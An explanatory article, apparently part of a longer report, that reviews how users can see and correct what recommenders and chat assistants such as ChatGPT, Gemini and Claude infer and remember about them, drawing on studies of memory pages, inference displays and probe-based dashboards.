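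YouTube objected that the study had misunderstood the controls. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, the company said the controls are designed not to filter out entire topics or viewpoints, because this could create echo chambers. If so, YouTube and its users disagreed about what the button was for. Somebody who clicks "Not interested" under the cookie dough video could be objecting to that video, its channel, medical stories in general or the shouting in the title, and YouTube can't tell which from the click alone.

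A list of named interests removes much of this ambiguity, as naming the laptop did for the robot. A user who removes "medical stories" has told the system what she is rejecting, and it can apply her choice to videos she hasn't seen. The system may still classify some videos differently than she would, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that how well this works will be limited by the information the system has about each item.

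The two companies' figures don't show which control works better, because Mozilla compared YouTube's buttons with having no effective feedback, while Meta compared a stronger filter with one that was already running. Mozilla's figures are also four years old, and YouTube may have changed its controls since. Mozilla's method would suit Instagram well. Outside researchers could ask volunteers to remove a topic and count how often it came back, which would supply the missing starting figure. Nobody appears to have published such a test of Your Algorithm yet.

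### More likes and less watching

Even an edit that the system follows exactly may not give people videos they enjoy more. Among users who had added at least one interest, Guo and colleagues compared the recommendations that matched an added interest with all the others:

| Response to recommended videos | Matching an added interest | Other recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 11.55% | 9.90% |
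| Requests for more, per request for less | 6.44 | 2.95 |
| Skipped within three seconds | 1.6 points higher | |
| Viewing time per video | 10% lower | |

People approved of the matching videos more often but watched them for less time. What people endorsed also differed from what they did in Wojtowicz and colleagues' film experiment. A person may sincerely want to see more about painting and still find it easier to keep watching the football clips the recommender has always shown her.

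The result may also have less interesting explanations. The system has little data on which painting videos suit a newcomer to the topic, so it may pick worse ones. Videos about hobbies may differ in length from the rest of the feed, which would affect viewing time. And people who have just asked for painting may tap "like" to teach the system, whatever they think of the video. The comparison was not randomised, so it can't separate these possibilities. The result also depends a good deal on what the matching videos are compared with. Guo and colleagues found that they did better on every measure than videos people had found through Instagram's search, with 1.9 times the rate of likes and 26% more viewing time.

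Researchers could test this more directly by ignoring the edits of randomly chosen users for a few weeks, then comparing how satisfied each group was with its feed and how well the system predicted its choices. Meta's removal experiment already had suitable groups, but the paper reports only whether users received matching videos. It therefore shows that adding an interest changes which videos users see, but leaves open whether it makes the preference model more accurate.

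It also gives no figure, in the main text or the appendix, for how many people edit their list. MovieLens got 12% of its most active users to do so with a pop-up and a prominent button, and most people on Instagram have probably thought less about their profile than somebody who rates films as a hobby. The labels on posts may help, because a user who sees "From Running" while scrolling can object to it there, without finding a settings page. For now, only Meta can know how often people tap the new labels.

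## Memory pages in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

Instagram's interest list covers only part of a recommender that otherwise works with unreadable numbers, whereas most of what a chat assistant stores about its user is already text. The language model behind the assistant is the same for everyone, but software stores information about each user and adds some of it to the model's input before it answers. A line such as "User is vegetarian" can change every dinner suggestion the user gets. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now offer pages in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude where users can see and correct this text. However, an assistant often stores the same information in several places, and the page may show only one of them.

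### Notes, summaries and searches

ChatGPT's memory began as a list of notes called saved memories. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, they arrived in April 2024, and ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation. They tended to go out of date. For example, a note that a user was in Singapore could still affect restaurant suggestions after she got home.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which goes through past chats and writes up what seems useful. The version released in June 2026 can replace "You're going to Singapore in July" with "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. An assistant can also search old conversations when they are relevant to a new question. Claude does this when the user asks about an earlier chat, and the search appears as a step in the conversation.

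How a user corrects an error depends on the method. She can fix a note by editing it. A summary is harder to correct because the software keeps updating it from her chats, and the next update could undo her edit. With search, there may be no statement about her to edit, only the conversation.

OpenAI reports that the new version is better at recalling facts, following preferences and keeping up with the passage of time. Its tests reward ChatGPT for using correct information about the user. They don't show what happens when the information is wrong and the user tries to remove it.

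### What users can see and change

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describe the current controls for two of the assistants. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes the third:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the page shows | A written summary, or for some users an older list of saved memories | Bulleted statements grouped by subject | Short files, one for each topic |
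| Correcting by hand | Highlight a passage and enter a correction | Rewrite or delete any line | Edit or delete any topic |
| Correcting by request | On the page or in a chat | In a box on the page | In a chat |
| Other material the assistant can use | Past chats, files, connected apps such as Gmail | Past chats, Gmail, YouTube and other Google apps | Past chats, through search on paid plans |

OpenAI says ChatGPT's summary may leave things out. The Sources feature can list the chats, memories, files or emails that contributed to an answer, though the list may be incomplete. Like Instagram's "From Running" label, it lets users discover a wrong inference when it affects them, and they may be able to correct it there or mark the source as not relevant.

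In a thread on OpenAI's forum titled *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user called the change from a list to a summary really disruptive because they had relied on saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer". A list can keep an instruction exactly as the user worded it, but a summary can rephrase or drop it. It's unclear how many other people used the list this way.

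Claude moved in the other direction. It used to summarize the user's chats every 24 hours, but now saves separate topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Anthropic says the list of topics contains everything Claude remembers, the strongest claim of completeness among the three companies. But a paying user can also ask Claude to search old chats, which may contain much that was never saved as a topic.

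By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. If the user allows it to save them, a notice appears each time it does. Anthropic describes no such notice for ordinary topics, so Claude could save a hobby the user doesn't have without the user noticing.

### Gemini's Memory summary

Google has begun offering its Memory summary to American users with a paid plan. Users can open it in the web version of Gemini under Settings and then Personal Intelligence, Google's name for personalisation based on their chats and other Google apps. Gemini produces a list of statements about the user, sorted into categories such as personal data, career and interests. According to Engadget, the list tends to include the names of people's pets.

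The user can click a pen icon to rewrite or delete any line, then save the result. She can also type a request such as "I gave up the guitar last year" into a box below the list. According to TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary*, Gemini asks a follow-up question when a request is unclear. YouTube's "Not interested" button had no follow-up question, so the system had to infer what the user was rejecting.

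A separate Memory history page shows when information was added or changed. Facebook's interest page had no history when Andreou and colleagues studied it. The date of a false statement could help the user work out which conversation led to it, though a link to that conversation would be more useful.

The TechRadar reporter, Eric Hal Schwartz, found that Gemini had mistaken his experiments with the chatbot for real interests. He points out that someone who asks about a hobby doesn't necessarily practise it. This was also the most common kind of error on Instagram's interest list. A journalist who tests chatbots will run into it more than most people, but it could affect anyone who asks questions for a relative or a colleague.

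### One wrong hobby

Suppose a woman asks her assistant which telescope is best for a beginner, without mentioning that it is a present for her nephew. The assistant saves "Interested in astronomy". A few weeks later she asks for ideas for a weekend away, and the assistant says that since she enjoys astronomy, she might like somewhere with dark skies. She opens the memory page and deletes the line.

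The original question about telescopes is still in her chat history. The error has also spread to the chat about the weekend, where she is less likely to look for it. OpenAI warns that deleting a saved memory does not remove mentions of the information from past conversations. To remove it completely, she would have to delete the memory and the chat where she first shared the information, then check the memory summary, her other chats, her files and any connected apps. (OpenAI may also keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.)

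If she bought the telescope online, there is probably a receipt in her email. In March 2026, before the Memory summary existed, Google told Gemini users that to delete something Gemini had learned from a connected app, they had to delete every chat containing the information and disconnect the app. Otherwise, Gemini might find the information again in the connected app or use it from the remaining chats.

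Some people will try deleting the chat or turning memory off instead. The effect depends on the product:

| What she does | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the telescope chat | A separate saved memory made from it can remain | Gemini stops drawing on that chat | Memories made from it remain |
| Turns memory off | Past chats remain, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if she turns it on again | Gemini saves nothing new but keeps what it has learned | She can pause memory, which keeps it unused, or reset it, which deletes everything |

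Under Claude's earlier system, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the memory summary. It no longer does, so a user who learned how memory worked a year ago could now misunderstand what deletion does.

If she deleted only the line "Interested in astronomy", it might come back. ChatGPT can form new memories from old chats when a user turns memory back on, so it could plausibly infer the same interest from the telescope question again. None of the three companies describes a safeguard like Instagram's, which stops later inferences from undoing a user's removals.

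She might do better to replace the line with "Bought a telescope for her nephew and isn't interested in astronomy herself". The new sentence explains why she asked the old question, which would still look like evidence of a hobby if she only deleted the line. This is a reasonable guess about how a language model would treat the two cases, but it needs testing.

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option would suit her less well. OpenAI says it reduces future references to the information without deleting the source. That is useful for a restriction, such as a request not to mention a former partner, but she wants the assistant to stop treating something false as true.

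### Who starts a memory

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a real case similar to the telescope example. When a user asked ChatGPT for "bands like Nirvana", it saved "User likes Nirvana." The user may well have liked Nirvana, but could also have been choosing music for a friend's party.

Researchers analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved memories for 65 of them. The researchers searched the user message that triggered each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found a request in only 84 of 2,050 cases.

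Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, reached nearly the same result with a different group of people. Their software also caught misspelled requests and covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu:

| | Dash and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|
| Memory entries | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| People with at least one entry | 65 | 766 |
| Where participants lived | Mostly the United States and Europe | India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria |
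| Recruited through | Prolific | Clickworker |
| Entries with no detected request | 96% | 95% |

The two datasets are very unlikely to overlap. Only about three of the 80 people in the first study lived outside the United States and Europe, and the second study recruited through a different website.

The methods are less independent, because both teams looked for set phrases in the message just before ChatGPT saved something. Both could therefore miss a request such as "keep this in mind from now on". But even if each search had missed as many requests as it found, ChatGPT would still have saved more than 90% of the memories without being asked.

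OpenAI has given different impressions of how ChatGPT saves memories. Its page *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes saved memories as details that the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. But OpenAI also said, in documentation that Dash and colleagues quote, that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. Zaman and Hoque therefore go a little far when they argue that their result contradicts the company's emphasis on user control, though a reader could easily have taken automatic saving for the exception.

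Automatic saving is acceptable in itself, since a preference model has to infer things that people don't say, but somebody who never asked for a memory may have no reason to check it. ChatGPT can display a "memory updated" notice, but when Zaman and Hoque tried it, the notice did not always appear.

Both studies cover ChatGPT's older saved memories. Its newer background process doesn't depend on user requests, so whether users can find and correct the results now matters more than what share of memories they request themselves.

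### How accurate the memories were

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. They measured how many of a memory's words appeared in the user's text, and they counted earlier memories ChatGPT had written as part of that text. When they compared memories only with the message that had triggered them, the figure fell to 47%. Because the measure counts shared words, "User likes Nirvana" would get some credit if the user had typed "Nirvana", whether or not she likes the band.

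A second check is more informative. A language model read each memory alongside the user's history and judged how well the history supported it:

| Support for the memory | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

Participants who had any memories had about 32 on average, so roughly three per person had weak support or none. Some ratings were too low because the language model couldn't see files that users had uploaded. But nobody asked the participants whether the memories were true, and a statement can follow closely from a conversation and still be wrong about the person, as with the telescope.

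A language model classified 52% of the entries as containing psychological information, and 73% of those, or about 38% of all entries, as describing a preference, wish or goal. Much of a memory page is therefore a preference model written in sentences.

Zaman and Hoque, who studied health information, add that ChatGPT can turn a passing complaint into something that looks permanent. One of their examples is a memory that the user has a persistent dry cough. (They changed identifying details in their examples to protect participants.) A saved memory stays until someone or something updates it, even if the user has recovered.

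### What people think the assistant remembers

Users may not look for such errors because they misunderstand what memory is. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only as long as one conversation. Others thought their chats became part of the model's training data. A third group imagined a program that picked out and summarised important points, which is closer to how saved memories work. Many said they didn't know.

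The second group had confused two real but separate processes. OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off, while ChatGPT's memory personalises the user's own answers. The misunderstanding of the people who thought memory ended with the conversation was riskier, because they would see no need to check a memory page.

Participants described several kinds of inaccurate memory. One researcher who had asked about combustion found that it came up in unrelated course material. Another said that ChatGPT kept changing code to fit the first requirement they had given, so they had to start over. The second complaint may have been about how the model handled one long conversation rather than its memory across chats, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants mixed up different kinds of memory.

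Participants also complained that they couldn't tell which memories ChatGPT was using. One pointed out that it showed a notice when it updated a memory but not when it used one. ChatGPT's Sources feature now partly addresses that complaint. Other participants wanted to edit memories themselves, approve changes before they took effect, or see and delete what the system had inferred about them. One doubted that deleting a memory removed it from OpenAI's database.

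Participants were describing what they wanted, not what people do when they have the controls. One participant had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. The sample was also young and well educated, so it can't show how common these beliefs are among ChatGPT's users.

### Whether ChatGPT's account matches its list

In July 2025, users could check what information ChatGPT had about them by asking it or by reading the list of saved memories in the settings. In *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough*, Joshi (2025) describes asking ChatGPT what information it had about the writer's personal life from all their past interactions. The answer did not fully match the list. Joshi suspected that ChatGPT had searched old chats to answer, while the list contained only a selection of stored notes.

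Users can still expect this kind of mismatch. OpenAI now says that the memory summary doesn't include everything ChatGPT remembers, and it suggests asking the chatbot for more detail. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, the summary may be sound, but it is not complete. A user looking for errors would have to read the page and also question the chatbot, and even then she couldn't be sure she had found everything.

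Joshi also found that ChatGPT had saved several versions of an instruction to ask questions one at a time but didn't reliably follow them. No memory page would reveal this failure, because the stored preference was correct and visible. OpenAI says that its newer system follows preferences better, but its evidence comes from its own tests. Joshi's account covers only one person's use of an earlier version.

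A third complaint was that users couldn't keep health information out of work tasks. They now have more options. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project and leaves out sensitive topics unless the user allows them, and ChatGPT offers project-only memory in some settings. Joshi wanted finer control, such as telling the assistant to recall conversations about health only when asked for health advice.

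### Whether people find and fix the errors

None of the studies described here tested whether people can find a wrong memory, correct it and get different answers. The closest is an experiment in *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) on keeping unwanted information out of memory from the start.

The researchers asked 146 people about things they had told an AI assistant and later wanted it to forget. They sorted the 179 answers into 15 categories, which included moments of emotional vulnerability as well as the usual sensitive topics. They then built FENCE, a filter that lets users choose which categories to protect. When a conversation touches on one of them, the assistant can still use the information in that conversation, but nothing from it enters long-term memory unless the user makes an exception.

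Fifteen people tried both FENCE and the usual method of cleaning up memories afterwards. They described FENCE as more usable and trustworthy, and said they better understood what the system would remember and why. All of them had wanted an assistant to forget something, so they were probably more receptive to the idea than most users.

FENCE is a tool for restrictions, so it would not have helped the woman with the telescope. Her problem was the false conclusion the assistant drew from her question, and she had no reason to protect the question itself.

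Researchers could test that case. With volunteers' consent, they could add a few false hobbies to each person's memory, along with chats that might have led to them, and count how many each person found. They could then ask the assistant for weekend ideas many times, since its answers vary, and count how often it suggested stargazing before any correction, after the volunteer deleted the false hobby from memory, and after she also deleted the chat.

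## Showing people what a chatbot could conclude about them

A memory page lists the notes an assistant has stored, but a language model could draw many more conclusions from the same chats. To see how people react to such conclusions, Monteiro and colleagues built the Reflective Layer, a research tool that shows people what a language model can infer from their exported ChatGPT history.

### From a sick-leave note to a health problem

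In the example of Alice's request for sick leave, the tool processes her messages in five steps:

1. A small language model extracts facts and links each one to its message. Alice asked for help with a sick-leave note, woke up with a fever again, and said she could send a client handoff that night.
2. The software finds related facts in her other conversations, favouring recent ones.
3. A more capable model combines the facts into inferences and gives each a confidence score. "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick" gets 78%. Another inference is that she may have an ongoing health problem.
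4. The same model scores how sensitive each inference is. It considers the kind of information, the social setting, whether she would expect the inference, and what harm disclosure could do. The one about work pressure scores 84%.
5. The model merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and adjusts the confidence scores.

The confidence score is the language model's own estimate, so 78% doesn't mean that 78 of every 100 such inferences are true. The inference about Alice's health seems to depend largely on the word "again". If she had flu in January and an unrelated infection in March, the inference is wrong.

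The tool used at most 100 recent conversations and four messages from each, taken from the beginning and end, to keep the process short enough for a study session. It could therefore miss a remark in the middle such as "this is for my sister". Even so, it produced an average of 411 inferences per person from 208 messages. Reading 411 inferences at half a minute each would take nearly three and a half hours.

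### What 18 users thought of the inferences

The study had 18 participants in the United States, all regular ChatGPT users. They explored their inferences for about 15 minutes, then picked one from each of six categories: identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. The software added the most sensitive remaining inference in each category. One person had only a single inference about relationships, so the participants rated 215 in total:

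| Participants' judgment | Inferences |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 166 (77.2%) |
| Neither accurate nor inaccurate | 15 (7.0%) |
| Inaccurate | 34 (15.8%) |
| Accurate, but not worth the system knowing | 23 |
| Accurate, but uncomfortable | 15 |
| Inaccurate and uncomfortable | 22 |

(The 34 comes from subtraction, and the last three rows are subsets of the others.) About two-thirds of the inaccurate inferences made people uncomfortable, compared with 9% of the accurate ones. Fixing every error would still have left at least 15 uncomfortable inferences.

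People rated only about 3% of the tool's inferences, and those weren't a random sample, so the 77.2% doesn't estimate the tool's overall accuracy. The wording may also have made some inferences easy to accept, since almost anyone with a job "may feel work pressure while sick". Showing participants some inferences from a stranger's history would have revealed how many they would accept even when the inferences weren't based on their own.

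The mistakes had familiar causes. The tool treated a detail from a job description that one participant had pasted in as a fact about them. It gave another participant the wrong name and interpreted a third participant's single request as a habit.

People objected to accurate inferences for different reasons. Twelve of the 18 participants described inferences unrelated to their main use of ChatGPT. One of them used it for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Nine questioned whether particular inferences would be useful, and five found some too sensitive. One participant was uneasy about an inference from legal records that concerned gender identity, and another did not want the tool to reveal unpublished research.

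Most people still enjoyed the experience. They rated their interest at 4.33 out of 5 and how upset they felt at 1.67. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and average comfort depended heavily on whether an inference was intrusive and surprising:

| Type of inference | Number | Average comfort, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
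| Neither | 82 | 4.82 |

People's discomfort with intrusive inferences is to be expected, because the survey defined intrusive as feeling like "a violation of my personal boundaries". The effect of surprise is more informative. Fifteen participants were concerned about how the system could have inferred something about them, or what else it might infer. Some of the discomfort may come from not realising what a language model can infer. If so, an early example could help people decide what to type. However, the middle row contains only 12 inferences, and the study didn't test whether a warning like this would help.

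### Why a delete button is not enough

Participants also rated how comfortable they were with three uses of each inference:

| Inferences | ChatGPT's owner improving conversations | Advertisers choosing ads | Other companies' tools acting for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| About interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| About relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

When Monteiro and colleagues analysed all the ratings together, accuracy did not significantly predict comfort with any of these uses. People were more comfortable letting the chat company use an inference if they thought it was useful for the system to know, but usefulness made no difference to their comfort with advertisers. Making a profile more accurate is therefore unlikely to make people willing to share it with advertisers, so they need a way to restrict who can use it. They also need a way to correct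 it, because a false inference can distort the chatbot's answers even if it is hidden from advertisers.

Alice could both correct inferences and limit how they are used. If her fevers were unrelated, she should correct the inference about an ongoing health problem. If she does feel pressure to work while sick, she might let the assistant use that inference when helping with emails but keep it from advertisers. Deleting that inference would take useful information away from the assistant without showing why she objected.

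Some inferences also need an expiry date. One participant wanted ChatGPT to use certain information in a single chat and then forget it. Such an inference isn't false or secret, so correcting or restricting it doesn't quite fit. The researchers therefore propose expiry as a separate control.

The survey paired each recipient with a single purpose, so it can't show whether participants distrusted advertisers as companies or disliked advertising in general. The difference matters because, as the researchers note, OpenAI has introduced ads based on the context of conversations. A user who trusts OpenAI to improve its answers may not want it to use the same inferences to choose ads. A restriction should therefore name the purpose as well as the company. The low rating for other companies' tools is less certain because about half of the participants didn't distinguish these tools from advertisers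 in their reasoning.

### What the source messages let people check

According to Monteiro and colleagues, participants used the messages linked to each inference to tell whether the tool had misread the context or made something up, and to decide what to correct and what to restrict. The links can help in several situations:

| What the user finds in the message | What she can do |
|---|---|
| She pasted in somebody else's words | Reject the inference, because the text wasn't about her |
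| She asked once, for a particular task | Correct the claim that it is a habit or lasting interest |
| The message doesn't support the inference | Reject it as invented |
| The inference is right, but she wrote the message for another purpose | Restrict its use or let it expire |

A link shows what the model started from but not the general knowledge it added, such as assumptions about how employees feel when they are ill. A link can also make an error more convincing, as with the fishing videos in the Instagram example.

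The tool also ranks inferences by sensitivity, which helps people find private information quickly but could put a harmless mistake, such as a false interest in astronomy, near the bottom of a list of 400.

The Reflective Layer used OpenAI's models but had no access to ChatGPT's record of the participants. It showed what a company could infer from their chats, but ChatGPT may never have drawn the same conclusions. Participants rated their familiarity with AI at an average of 4.3 out of 5, so people less familiar with AI might be more surprised or find the display harder to follow. The study recorded what participants wanted to do with the inferences about them but did not test the effect of any corrections. Its results are good evidence that people object to inferences for different reasons, but they don't show that people could use the proposed controls well.

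### TalkTuner's dashboard

An earlier project, TalkTuner, tried to show users what a chatbot had already assumed about them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They used Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta whose internal numbers researchers can read and change. A panel beside the chat displayed the user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage. A chatbot's assumptions about these traits can affect which clothes or holidays it suggests, although the traits themselves are not preferences.

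As Llama processes a conversation, each of its layers represents the text as lists of 5,120 numbers. The researchers read these with linear probes, small formulas that predict an attribute from the numbers. A probe for "female" has one weight for each number and calculates

P(female) = σ(w · x),

where x is the list of numbers, w is the list of weights and σ is the logistic function used earlier for choices between films.

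To find the weights, the researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had two language models write 13,900 conversations, playing users of a given age, gender, education or status. At the end of each conversation, the researchers added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is", recorded Llama's internal numbers at that point, and fitted the probes to predict the assigned attribute. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations the researchers had held back.

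Users could also change a reading by setting an attribute to 0% or 100%. The software then shifted Llama's internal numbers in the matching direction:

new x = x + Nv,

where v is the direction for the attribute and N is the strength of the shift. The researchers took the directions from a second set of probes, which changed the answers more reliably. They tested 30 questions per attribute, shifting the numbers in opposite directions and asking GPT-4 to match each answer to the right kind of user. It succeeded for 93% to 100% of the questions. Some of the changes were worrying. Llama first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after a shift towards low socioeconomic status it claimed that there were no direct flights.

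### What people did with the dashboard

Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, used TalkTuner to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, its estimates of their age, gender and education were 78% accurate on average. Across all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women, but this gap is uncertain because the study included only 8 men and 11 women. Participants strongly wanted to see the estimates, rating this 6.11 out of 7, although five described it as uncomfortable.

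The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man, and TalkTuner's dashboard showed that the chatbot had concluded he was a woman. This gave him a clear reason to correct the chatbot, but TalkTuner didn't link conclusions to evidence, so he couldn't see which of his words had led to this one.

Participants deliberately entered false details in the dashboard to see how the chatbot treated other people. When one man set his socioeconomic status towards low, the chatbot cut his ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days. A woman found that she got better answers when she set her gender to male, and was sad that the best setting didn't match who she was. The dashboard was useful for exposing unequal treatment, but a system that stored every edit as a fact would learn false information from people who were experimenting or trying to get a better answer.

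Chen and colleagues compared the readings with what participants reported about themselves, but they did not measure whether correcting a reading improved the advice. Their tests show that edits can have an effect, which cannot be shown for most profile pages, but it remains unclear whether users benefit.

### How reliable the readings are

Later work casts doubt on the probes' high accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, without using Llama at all:

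| Attribute | TalkTuner's probes | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% |

The language models had written the conversations to reflect each attribute, so the text itself revealed the attributes. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by one language model and tested it on those by the other, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote the text. The probes' accuracy therefore can't establish that Llama has an internal picture of the user, although, as Garg acknowledges, these results don't prove that it lacks one.

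*Artificial Impressions* (2025) reports that probes for language models' impressions of warmth and competence did better than a baseline that only counted words. TalkTuner provides separate evidence, since shifting Llama's internal numbers changed its answers. But this shows only what happens when someone shifts the numbers in a certain direction. The guess on the dashboard may have had little influence on the answer before the shift.

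Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, separated what users state from what a model infers. They trained probes for three small open models on short introductions in which simulated users either stated a demographic attribute or gave no information about it. The simulated users then asked for advice six times about things, such as foods and hobbies, that were either neutral or stereotypically associated with a particular group.

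After conversations on stereotypically Asian topics, the probes classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of cases for Gemma and 24.6% for a newer Llama model, compared with 7.4% and 0% after neutral topics. Stereotypes could also override what users had said. Even after users had stated their gender, the probes for Llama got it wrong up to 38.6% of the time. The readings themselves were also faulty, drifting towards "child" for both Llama and Gemma in neutral conversations where users had not mentioned their age.

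When the simulated user asked directly about an attribute such as race, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers. But these assumptions sometimes appeared in responses to other requests. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote a story about the user's "own culture" that featured Korean street food and K-pop. An imperfect dashboard might therefore alert users to assumptions they would be unlikely to discover by asking the chatbot.

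The same study suggests that correcting an assumption may be easier than removing it. Shifting the models' numbers towards the identity a user had stated was highly effective, but shifting them towards "no information" mostly failed, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions. A woman might be able to make the chatbot treat her as a woman, but not to stop it from guessing her gender. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested only small models and scripted conversations, so a commercial chatbot might respond differently.

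### A map of what someone has watched

Some tools show inferences without letting people change them. *Algorithmic Mirror* (Kondo, Dunnell and colleagues, 2025) turns people's YouTube histories into a map on which each dot is a video and similar videos appear close together. A language model labels the topics and summarises the part of the map on screen, and a slider shows how the person's viewing has changed over the years. Like the Reflective Layer, the tool simulates what a platform might infer and has no access to the platform's own model.

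Fourteen people, all with university degrees, tried the mapping tool on YouTube histories of 20,000 to 40,000 videos. Nine found its categories and summaries accurate. One noticed that it had labelled fitness videos "weight loss", and thought that watching such videos could bring ads about losing weight. Users could not send corrections to YouTube through the tool, because Kondo and colleagues built it to help people think about their viewing and how platforms use it.

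Twelve participants said that seeing what a chatbot could conclude from their YouTube history helped them consider whether what they watched matched their goals and interests. One was shocked by how much time they had spent on videos they hadn't really wanted to watch, and compared it to eating junk food without a mirror. This participant had no false inference to correct, and hiding the history from advertisers wouldn't have helped. They might have wanted YouTube to recommend fewer of the videos it had correctly predicted they would watch.
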